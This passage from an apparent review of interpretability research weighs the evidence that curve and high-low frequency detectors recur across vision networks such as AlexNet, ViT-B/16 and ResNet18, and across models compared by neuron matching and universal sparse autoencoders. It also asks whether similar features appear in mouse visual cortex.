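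AlexNet provides some independent support, because Schubert and colleagues found their detectors in its second convolutional layer, where Entezari and Bair had counted their blur-contrast boundary units.

There is less evidence from networks trained on other data. Schubert and colleagues found what they called "candidate" detectors for three directions (down-up, left-right and up-down) in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, and later described them as approximate. They don't report a full family or a factorization for this network.

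Konz and colleagues' classifier shows that ResNet-18 retains the relevant information somewhere, but not that it has neurons dedicated to it.

### Every unit in AlexNet

More than a year before *Zoom In*, the neuroscientists Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) ran a controlled test related to curves on another network, AlexNet. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, they showed it 362 simple white shapes on a black background, which earlier researchers had designed for recordings from monkeys. Rather than picking promising neurons first, they analyzed all 22,096 distinct units, leaving out copies of the same unit at other positions, except those that responded to too few or too many of the shapes.

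For each unit, they fitted a model in which the response depends on how sharply a piece of the shape's boundary bends and on where that piece lies. Up to a constant factor, the predicted response to a piece of boundary is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\Big)$$

where $c$ is the curvature, from hollow through straight to sharply pointed, and $a$ is the direction of the piece as seen from the centre of the shape. The unit's preferred values are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ measure how tolerant it is of other values.

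The model fitted many units well. Its predictions correlated at 0.78 with the responses of unit 113 in the second convolutional layer. That unit responded most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left, and the eight shapes that activated it most all had one.

Pospisil and colleagues also ran two controls that the Circuits researchers' comparisons lack. First, they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. The correlation was then below 0.07 for 99% of units, whereas it had been above 0.07 for 99% of units with the real responses, so the model can't fit just any set of numbers. Second, they tested a copy of AlexNet with random weights. About 14% of its units still had a correlation above 0.5, but none reached the highest values in the trained network. The architecture alone therefore produces some tuning to boundaries, so finding a few weakly tuned neurons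 doesn't show that training produced their tuning.

This study's test of AlexNet is the most careful for any of the three or so networks examined closely, but the feature isn't quite the same. A unit that prefers a sharp point passes the test, while the Circuits researchers explicitly excluded detectors of sharp corners. The study therefore shows that training gives AlexNet many units tuned to boundary shape, but not how many are curve detectors or whether these form a family with preferred orientations spaced around the circle. Hamblin and colleagues describe an AlexNet neuron for concentric circles that seems to combine separate circuits for arcs at different rotations, which suggests that AlexNet does have such detectors.

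### Curves in a vision transformer

All these networks are convolutional, so their detectors may match because of the sliding window. Vision transformers process images differently, so they offer a way to test this.

The model, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of the usual size into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer then updates these lists in two steps. In the attention step, each patch takes in information from the other patches, however far away, with weights that the network calculates for each image. In the second step, a small network processes each patch's list separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. InceptionV1 instead applies the same fixed weights to each small neighbourhood of the image.

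A convolutional network that detects a curve can detect the same curve a few pixels to the left without learning anything new, but a vision transformer lacks this built-in ability within a patch. For example, one of its earliest features responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner fits the grid of patches, not if a border between patches splits it.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features from three transformers: ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images; DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images; and CLIP, trained to match images with captions. The researchers used sparse autoencoders because single neurons in these models are hard to interpret. They labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

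The researchers found features that looked like curve detectors in the second layer of ViT-B/16, and repeated the Circuits researchers' tuning test on them. Each feature responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered the whole range of angles. The text doesn't give the number of curve features. The researchers chose them by inspecting the labelled sample, so the plots can't show what fraction of the layer's features detect curves, or how many curve detectors the sample missed.

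To make the plots, they drew images with a curve in every patch and varied the angle and curvature. The value they plotted for feature $i$ at angle $\theta$ is

$$T_i(\theta) = \max_{\kappa}\,\max_{p}\; z_i(p;\theta,\kappa)$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation at patch $p$ and $\kappa$ is the curvature. Taking the maximum over curvature hides something important. A feature that fires at 10 for a single curvature and at 0 for all others gets the same value as one that fires at 10 for every curvature. In InceptionV1, the Circuits researchers plotted angle and curvature separately, and drew angles and straight edges to check that the neurons preferred smooth arcs. Without such checks, a feature that responds mainly to nearly straight lines could pass as a curve detector.

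The plots also show activations without comparing them with the feature's usual level, so it is hard to judge whether the drawn curves excited the transformer's features strongly or only a little. Gorton, who ran the same kind of test on InceptionV1's sparse features, reported responses in standard deviations to show how unusually strong they were.

The mixed3b detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, which depart from a straight line by only about half a pixel across a patch 16 pixels wide. Curves that visibly bend within one patch must be much tighter, so these features may be closer to the small curve detectors in InceptionV1's earlier layers than to the ten mixed3b neurons that the Circuits researchers studied.

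Even so, this is the best evidence of a matching family outside InceptionV1. One weakness is that the match is between sparse features rather than neurons. If a layer represents orientation continuously, a sparse autoencoder tends to cover the range with narrow features whether or not the network has separate detectors. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the transformer represents curve orientation than that it has a family of curve detectors.

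The same study also has the only evidence on how a transformer builds these features. The researchers chose one feature in the third layer, number 801, which responds to the upper half of a curve, and estimated which earlier features influence it. For an earlier feature with activation $u$ and a later one with activation $d$, the estimate is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

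where $m$ is the quantity to explain, here the activation of feature 801, and $u'$ is the earlier feature's median activation. The estimate multiplies how far the earlier feature is from its usual value by how strongly a small change in it would affect $m$ through the later feature. The researchers kept the features with the highest scores in each layer.

The researchers found that colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and curve and line detectors combine into feature 801. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in the same order, and the researchers call the two circuits mechanistically similar.

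The order is similar, but that isn't enough to show that the circuits match. In InceptionV1, the convincing detail is that the positive weights lie along an arc. The transformer study averages each feature over all patches, which makes the circuit small enough to read but discards the positions needed to check for an arc. It also leaves out what the attention steps do. Any sensible way to build curves would probably start with contrast and lines, so finding this order is less surprising than finding the arc would be.

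To check the estimated connections, the researchers tested their method on circuits for object categories in 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They measured how much later features weaken when the earlier features in the circuit are disabled. ViT-B/16 scored 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features. So the method finds real influences, but randomly chosen features also score fairly high. The researchers don't report this test for the curve circuit, which rests on a single feature.

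DINOv2 and CLIP provide less evidence. The study found similar proportions of each kind of feature in them, including a category for lines. Because that category includes both straight and curved lines, it doesn't establish that either model has curve detectors. The tuning test covers only ViT-B/16. The study lists low-frequency textures among the features that transformers share with convolutional networks, but doesn't report any detectors for a change from fine to coarse texture.

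### One curve in ResNet18

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied how a small residual network recognizes things at different sizes. Longon looked for channels that prefer a small version of a feature at a block's input and a larger version at the block's end, before the network adds the two signals. The sum also had to respond about equally to both sizes (within a ratio of 2 to 3). In two of the blocks, about 18% of channels met these criteria, 23 in one and 46 in the other.

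One of Longon's examples, channel 215, is a "complex curve", a neuron similar to a curve detector that he identified by eye from feature visualizations. He didn't rotate the curve, look for other orientations or trace weights, and he didn't examine any high-low frequency detectors. The channel is also in the third of the network's four groups of blocks, which is rather deep for an ordinary curve detector, so it may respond to something more complicated.

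The study is more useful for what it suggests about circuits. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 also tolerate a wide range of radii, and *Curve Detectors* attributes this partly to neurons in an earlier layer that respond to several nested curves of increasing size. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so if ResNet18 gets the same tolerance by adding a small curve to a large one, the two networks build similar detectors differently. One example that nobody has tested with drawn curves can't establish this, but it is a reason not to assume that similar neurons have similar circuits. Longon himself calls for a circuit-level analysis.

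### The results side by side

| Network | Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 | Curves | Visual comparison | Similar neurons |
| Networks trained on Places365 | Curves | Observation, without details | Curve neurons with combing |
| AlexNet | Boundary shape, including sharp points | 362 drawn shapes, all distinct units, untrained copy as a control | Many tuned units; the best fits only after training |
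| AlexNet, InceptionV4, ResNetV2-50 | High-low frequency | Visual comparison | Similar neurons at 29% to 33% of depth |
| AlexNet, InceptionV3, ResNetV2-50 | High-low frequency | Factorized weights, one step | A fine-texture and a coarse-texture group in each |
| AlexNet trained on Places | High-low frequency | Visual comparison | "Candidate" detectors for three directions |
| ResNet-18 | High-low frequency | Classifier trained on the network's activity | Information present; no neurons identified |
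| ViT-B/16 | Curves | Drawn curves, sparse features | Together cover all angles |
| ViT-B/16 | Curves | Estimated influences on one feature | Contrast, then lines, then curves |
| DINOv2, CLIP | Lines and curves as one category | Labelling by hand | Present; no tuning test |
| ResNet18 | One "complex curve" | Visualizations at two sizes | Responds to both sizes |

No network in the table has both a matching family and a matching circuit for the same feature. ViT-B/16 comes closest for curves, and AlexNet for high-low frequency detectors.

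Some obvious tests are hard to find in the literature. One is to train the same design from several random seeds and count the curve detectors each time. Another is to run drawn curves through a self-supervised model such as DINOv2, or through the early layers of a newer convolutional network such as ConvNeXt. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a ConvNeXt, but on its final stage, which is too late in the network to test for early curve detectors. *Image Model Interpretability*, an undated list of open research problems, includes the questions of how well Circuits methods would work on ResNet and ConvNeXt, and whether curve detectors appear suddenly during training.

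Part of the reason is probably that researchers turned to language models, which are the subject of the Transformer Circuits Thread, the successor to the series in Distill.

Reports of a network without curve detectors are equally hard to find. This scarcity would support universality if many people had looked, but someone who finds no curve detectors in a network may conclude that they searched badly, and has little reason to publish.

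### Do researchers find what they look for?

Even if every row of the table is correct, one could still doubt universality. The researchers knew what a curve detector looks like before they searched, chose the best matches, and published pictures of them. The calculation about accidental matches shows how easily such a search could find a similar neuron in every network.

This objection is strong against the comparisons in *Zoom In* but weaker against the later tests. Pospisil and colleagues tested every unit and used an untrained network to measure how much tuning arises without learning. In the transformer study, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. This guarded against favouring features over neurons, but the raters could still have seen curves where there were none. The tuning plots are a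 better safeguard against that error, because a feature mistaken for a curve detector would be unlikely to respond to drawn curves at just one angle.

The objection applies less to high-low frequency detectors in one respect, because Entezari and Bair came across them while looking for something else. But Schubert and colleagues also knew what to look for in the other networks once they had identified the detectors in InceptionV1.

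The other sceptical explanation is that the networks resemble each other because they learned from the same pictures. Nearly all the networks in the table classify ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 and CLIP learned in other ways, but the researchers trained the sparse autoencoders for them on ImageNet too, so the features describe how these models respond to those photographs.

For curves, this explanation does little to weaken the universality claim. Most photographs contain the outlines of objects, and Places365 has different pictures and labels from ImageNet. If curve detectors form because outlines are curved, they should form in any network that learns from ordinary photographs, which is most of what people would want from universality in practice. The claim would then be partly about photographs rather than neural networks, and it might fail for a network trained on other data, such as text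 or satellite images.

The objection is more serious for high-low frequency detectors, because ImageNet has many close-ups of a sharp object against a blurred background, while photographs of rooms and landscapes are more often in focus throughout. The network trained on Places has only weaker, "candidate" detectors, which would make sense if blur were an important cause, but a less thorough search could explain them just as well. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that one could invent a set of images on which the detectors would not form, but they expect them to form on most practical datasets.

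An experiment could distinguish these possibilities, and networks as small as InceptionV1 no longer take much computing power to train. Researchers would train the same design from several random seeds on each of three sets of images: ordinary photographs, photographs in focus throughout, and line drawings. They would then show every neuron the same drawn curves, angles and two-texture images, and count the detector families that pass a criterion fixed in advance, using untrained copies for comparison. If blur produces high-low frequency detectors, they should become rarer in the networks trained on sharp photographs, while the curve detectors remain. If both families persist even with line drawings, shared photographs can't be the explanation.

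## Whether the recurrence extends to deeper layers and to animal brains

Curve and high-low frequency detectors are early features, and a network may have few good alternatives at that stage. The "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues imagined would also need entries for later layers, where InceptionV1 has neurons for dog heads and cars. They also thought universality might be only partial, so that some lessons would transfer from one model to the next and researchers would have to learn the rest from scratch.

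The evidence suggests that networks share some features at every depth, but that many neurons in later layers have no close counterpart in other networks.

### Matching features by their responses

Someone who searches a new network for curve detectors knows what to look for. Later layers contain thousands of features that nobody has described, so researchers let a program find the matches. It runs the same images through two networks and measures how closely each neuron in one follows each neuron in the other. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

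$$\rho(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\frac{u_t-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the outputs of the two neurons at position $t$, $N$ is the total number of positions across all the images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's average and standard deviation. The result is 1 if the outputs rise and fall in proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

A high correlation can hide an important difference, as in Olah and colleagues' example of a fur detector and a dog-body detector. Suppose the fur detector fires at 5% of positions and the dog detector at 4%, and every dog in the photographs is furry, so the fur detector also fires wherever the dog detector does. If each neuron is simply on or off, their correlation is

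$$\frac{0.04 - 0.05\times 0.04}{\sqrt{0.05\times 0.95\times 0.04\times 0.96}} \approx 0.89$$

Most studies would count these two neurons as a match, even though only one of them responds to cats and fur coats. A later layer that has to tell dogs from cats could use only the other one.

A low correlation doesn't prove that two neurons detect different things, either. Suppose one neuron in each network responds to fur, but half of the variance in each neuron's output comes from other features that it stores in superposition. If these other features are unrelated between the two networks, the correlation is only 0.5.

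### The same network trained four times

Universality should be easiest to confirm in networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one copy, Li and colleagues found the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another copy.

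| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

In every layer, the best pairs were nearly perfect matches. The worst pairs in the first layer had correlations around 0.3, and Li and colleagues concluded that some features are rare and that networks don't always learn them.

The figure for the first layer is surprisingly high, given that the argument for universality starts from the accepted fact that first layers learn Gabor filters. But two networks can both learn Gabor filters with different angles and widths. If one has filters at 0, 30 and 60 degrees and the other at 15, 45 and 75, no filter in one has an exact counterpart in the other, though both networks represent edges at every angle.

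Li and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other copy, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. Predicting one neuron took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks represent much the same information but divide it differently among their neurons. The same could be true of the curve family, with detectors in different networks tuned to different orientations along the same loop.

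In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. The networks may differ in those layers, or the method may have failed. Correlation also depends on position, so it can be low even when two networks both detect eyes, if one responds a grid position to the left of the other.

AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in its second layer, where 63% of neurons had a match above 0.5. Li and colleagues did not identify curve or high-low frequency detectors among the matches, though their four networks would be good for counting them.

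### Neurons that recur in very different models

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for matching neurons among eight models that differ much more. Five recognize images, including ResNets and vision transformers trained with labels, captions or neither. The other three are image generators called generative adversarial networks (GANs). The researchers had a GAN generate pictures, showed these to the recognition models, and correlated the neurons' activity at every position. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. To compare more than two models, they kept only the GAN neurons that had a partner in each recognition model.

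They typically found about 50 shared concepts per set of images, such as pictures of one breed of dog. Some were simple, like the colour red, outlines and shading. Others were parts of objects, like a nose or a hand. Models with such different designs and training would be unlikely to share these concepts unless they are useful for images in general.

Still, 50 is a small number when each model has thousands of neurons. The matches also come from narrow sets of images, and two neurons that respond similarly to pictures of one breed of dog might not do so for pictures of churches. Two neurons can also be each other's closest match without being highly correlated, because matching depends only on rank.

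The researchers warn that correlations can be spurious. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, a matched pair of "tongue" neurons, one in each model, responded where the tongue would normally be. The name is probably wrong, and the neurons may respond to the surroundings of a tongue. But both responded when no tongue was visible, which makes it more likely that they detect the same thing.

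Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked what happens to these shared neurons as models grow. They matched image generators with recognition models of similar size, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and required each neuron to be the other's single closest match. The number of matches $R$ grew with the number of neurons $x$ roughly as

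$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their vision models had from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a 15-fold range. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about 5 times as many shared neurons, so the shared fraction falls to about a third of what it was.

The same procedure found few matches between untrained networks, with no systematic trend, so having more neurons to choose from does not by itself explain why bigger models have more matches. The curves fit the data very closely, but the exact exponents are less reliable because some series contain only three pairs of models, and a curve with two parameters can easily fit three points.

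Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by competition for neurons. Suppose the importance of features falls off as $r^{-\beta}$, where $r$ is a feature's rank and $\beta$ is above 1. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron represents feature $r$, compared with everything else mixed into that neuron. The network has a limited budget for clean representation, proportional to its number of neurons $N$, and spends it to maximize

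$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)$$

The logarithm means that making a clean feature even cleaner brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, another unit of budget must bring the same benefit wherever the network spends it. This gives

$$s_r = \max\Big(0,\ \Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta} - 1\Big)$$

Features ranked below $r_0$ get no clean neuron and remain in superposition. The total resources this allocation needs grow roughly as $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cutoff $r_0$ grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$. For $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta$ would be about 1.7.

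If different networks rank features in the same order, they give clean neurons to the same features, and a program can match those neurons across networks. The remaining neurons respond to mixtures of features that differ between networks. The model also predicts that the shared neurons become cleaner as networks grow. To check this, Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look at the 20 images that most activate each neuron and judge whether the neuron responds to a single coherent feature. In larger networks, GPT-5.4 judged more of the shared neurons coherent and fewer of the others.

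This check relies on top-activating images, a common weakness of such checks. Its result is consistent with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that the average neuron is harder to interpret in more accurate networks, because the shared neurons are a shrinking minority.

One model family, DINOv3, did not follow the trend, though its similar predecessor, DINOv2, did. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint on the activity of its inner layers, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how its neurons organize features. If so, a change in training method alone can disrupt the trend.

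This means that as networks grow, the periodic table of features gets longer but describes a smaller share of each network's neurons. It could still describe a larger share of the features, because the unmatched neurons may hold shared features in different mixtures, which matching single neurons can't detect.

### Features shared by three models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can look for shared features that no single neuron represents. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the final layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, and a ViT trained on labelled images. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a list of 6,144 feature strengths $z$, and its own set of directions $D_j$, which turns the list back into activations. At each step, training picks one model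 at random, encodes its activations $a_i$ as $z$, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three models from that one list. The loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\|a_j - z\,D_j\big\|$$

The list has to serve all three models, so training favours features that they have in common.

Thasarathan and colleagues scored how evenly each feature fires across the three models, from 0 if it fires in only one to 1 if it fires equally often in all three. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1. Another cluster scored around 0.6, close to the score of a feature that fires equally often in two models and never in the third ($\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$).

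This score ignores where a feature fires. It would be 1 even if the feature fired at 1% of positions in each model but never at the same ones. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a feature fires at the same place in all three models. On average, this happens about 34% of the times a feature fires in SigLIP, 33% in ViT and 27% in DINOv2. For the 100 or so features that contribute most to the reconstruction, the figure is between 50% and 80%. So the three models share a core of features and only partly share most of the rest.

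Thasarathan and colleagues also report that more important features tend to be more widely shared, with a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and how often it fires in all three models at once. This may be partly an artefact of measuring importance by a feature's average strength, because a feature that fires more often tends to have both a higher average and more chances to fire in all three models.

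Thasarathan and colleagues tested whether joint training changes what an SAE finds by comparing the shared features with those of SAEs trained on one model at a time. Only 38% of the shared features had a reasonably similar counterpart in ViT's own SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Randomly drawn directions had none. They take the unmatched features as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But joint training might also create features that fit the shared list but that no single model uses. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the same model would show how much SAEs disagree even without joint training.

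Some features were almost entirely specific to one model. DINOv2 had features for lines that converge in the distance, for scenes tilted to the left or right, and for the corners of box-shaped objects. This fits its training, which compared different views and crops of the same image. SigLIP had features that fire both for a thing and for text about it, which also fits its training. Such features count against a complete periodic table of visual features, since what a model learns depends on its task as well as on the visual world.

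Features that models share can still differ in strength and scale. The SAE found a "curves" feature in all three models, but it responded more strongly in DINOv2, especially to large curves. Images optimized to excite simple features in DINOv2 also showed those features at a larger scale. Two features listed under the same name in a table could therefore differ in size in a way that affects the next layer.

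### Transformers rely less on fine detail

Networks with different designs may also prefer different kinds of information. In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) compared more than 150 models. They used attribution methods, which produce a heatmap of the pixels that matter to a model's decision, and split each heatmap into waves of different spatial frequencies. The score is the average frequency, weighted by how much of the heatmap's energy each frequency $\omega$ contains:

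$$\Lambda = \sum_{\omega} \bar E(\omega)\,\omega$$

where the shares $\bar E(\omega)$ add up to 1. If 80% of the energy is at frequency 5 and 20% is at frequency 50, the score is 14.

More accurate models had lower scores, and transformers scored lower than convolutional networks of the same accuracy. It's unclear how large this second difference is, because Garity and colleagues call it a slight trend in their text but a pronounced preference in the caption to their graph.

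The measurement is also indirect, because it captures how finely detailed the heatmap is. A network that mostly uses coarse information can still produce a finely detailed heatmap because of how its layers pass signals back to the pixels. The study doesn't examine any neurons, so it doesn't show that transformers lack particular features. But if transformers do depend less on fine texture, they may have less use for high-low frequency detectors, which need fine texture on one side of their receptive field. That would be a good reason to look for these detectors in a transformer before assuming they are universal.

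### The test that "Zoom In" set for biology

Universality, if it holds for artificial networks, may also hold for brains. Olah and colleagues proposed a test in 2020. If artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists did not know about and then found in animals, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

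Curve detectors could not pass this test, because biologists had already found something similar in area V4 of the monkey's visual cortex. The resemblance is loose. Pasupathy and Connor found boundary tuning in V4 cells, and Pospisil and colleagues found it in AlexNet, but this tuning can also be a preference for sharp points. Showing V4 cells the same drawn arcs and angles that were shown to 3b:379 would allow a closer comparison, particularly if the experimenter rounded off the angles step by step.

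The best candidate for a confirmed prediction comes from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, studied the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They asked which image changes leave a neuron's response intact, a property called invariance.

Their method, the inception loop, resembles feature visualization. The researchers record the responses of many neurons to images, train a model to predict these responses, and use the model to create images that should excite a chosen neuron. Then they show the images to living animals to check the prediction. For each neuron, Ding and colleagues created a varied set of images that all excite it, much as the Circuits researchers varied their visualizations of 3a:136. The features that all the images share are probably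 the ones required to excite the neuron.

These images revealed neurons whose receptive field has two parts. One part responds to a fine texture even if the texture shifts, while the other responds to a coarse pattern only if it stays in place. In images that strongly activate the neurons, the division between the parts lines up with object boundaries where the spatial frequency changes. Ding and colleagues suggest that this helps the mouse separate objects from their surroundings.

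Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says in a press release from the University of Göttingen (2026) that the classic cells of V1 respond to edges between light and dark, whereas these two-part neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency. Schubert and colleagues had described high-low frequency detectors in nearly the same terms, as a kind of edge detector for the fineness of texture.

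### How close is the match?

The fine side matches well, but the coarse side less so. The standard model of V1's "complex" cells shows how a neuron can tolerate a shift in texture. It adds the squares of two filters that are a quarter of a cycle apart. For stripes with contrast $A$ at phase $\varphi$, the sum is

$$(A\cos\varphi)^2 + (A\sin\varphi)^2 = A^2$$

which doesn't depend on $\varphi$, so moving the stripes makes no difference. A single filter without squaring gives $A\cos\varphi$, which changes from $A$ to $-A$ when the stripes move by half a cycle. The two-part mouse neurons behave roughly as if they used the first rule on the fine side and the second on the coarse side.

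High-low frequency detectors are more alike in InceptionV1 and the mouse brain. In InceptionV1, the low-frequency group of inputs responds to coarse textures at nearly any rotation, so no particular pattern seems necessary. A good test would be to replace the coarse pattern with a different one of the same frequency. An InceptionV1 detector should keep firing, while a mouse neuron should respond much less. The two features are therefore related but unlikely to respond alike to every image.

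The order of discovery fits a successful prediction. Entezari and Bair described such units in AlexNet in 2019, *Zoom In* named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate in March 2020, and a preprint of the mouse study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, followed in 2023. The mouse researchers set out to study invariance in general, so they are also less likely to have found the pattern because they were looking for it. But the groups were not entirely separate. Olah and colleagues thank Sophia Sanborn for discussing connections between their work and neuroscience, and she co-authored the 2026 article, though not the preprint.

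But the test requires a feature unknown to biologists, and this one was not quite new because of the earlier work on texture boundaries in cats. Olah and colleagues' prediction was also vague. They mentioned the candidate in a parenthesis and did not name an animal or a brain area, or say how similar the feature would have to be. InceptionV1 also has many other families of features, so finding one of them in mice would mean more if neuroscientists also reported how many they looked for without success.

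Even so, the mouse study strengthens the case for high-low frequency detectors in a way that another artificial network could not, because mice don't learn to see from ImageNet, with its many blurred backgrounds. If mouse brains contain neurons that respond to a similar change in texture, the feature is probably useful for finding objects more generally. Blur may still be part of why it is useful, since eyes, like cameras, have a limited range of focus.

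Karantzas and colleagues (2026) found that a neuron's activity changes roughly linearly between the visual features that drive it most weakly and those that drive it most strongly. This held across species, and in both primary and lateral visual areas of the mouse. The sum for 3b:379 before the ReLU also has a recognizable feature at each end, with a matching curve at the top and an opposing curve at the bottom. But the ReLU discards the negative end, and many different systems could have features at both extremes, so this resemblance is much weaker evidence than the two-part neurons.

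### Why circuits remain largely untested

Universality also means that the same circuits connect the features, but nearly all of this evidence compares what neurons respond to, not the weights between them. Dravid and colleagues caution that the shared neurons they found don't capture all shared computation, some of which may lie in circuits or in combinations of neurons. The universal SAE uses only the final layer of each model, so it can't show how the earlier layers build a feature.

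Matching neurons across networks could be a first step towards testing whether their circuits are the same. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ in neighbouring layers of one network match $a'$ and $b'$ in another. If the circuits are the same, the weights from $a$ to $b$ should resemble those from $a'$ to $b'$. One could check this for every such pair and compare the result with randomly chosen pairs.

In Li and colleagues' data, 83% of first-layer neurons and 63% of second-layer neurons have a match at a threshold of 0.5, so about 52% of the connections between these layers have matches at both ends. Between the third and fourth layers, that share falls to about 3% (37% × 8%). This suggests that a program that matches single neurons could test early circuits fairly well but would leave out nearly everything in the middle of the network. Matching SAE features in several layers might cover more, but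 researchers would have to work out the connections between features, which are harder to read than the weights between neurons.

In the mouse study, Ding and colleagues analysed some wiring using MICrONS, a dataset that combines a detailed map of connections in a piece of mouse visual cortex with recordings of its neurons. They found that excitatory neurons tend to be more invariant than the neurons that send them input, and that less invariant neurons form more connections. This fits the idea that a visual system builds more invariant features from less invariant ones, as artificial networks do.

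It doesn't test the circuit of fine-texture and coarse-texture inputs that Schubert and colleagues described. Testing that circuit would require tracing the inputs of individual two-part neurons and finding out what each input responds to and where. The inhibitory neurons would matter as much as the excitatory ones, because half of the proposed circuit is inhibitory.
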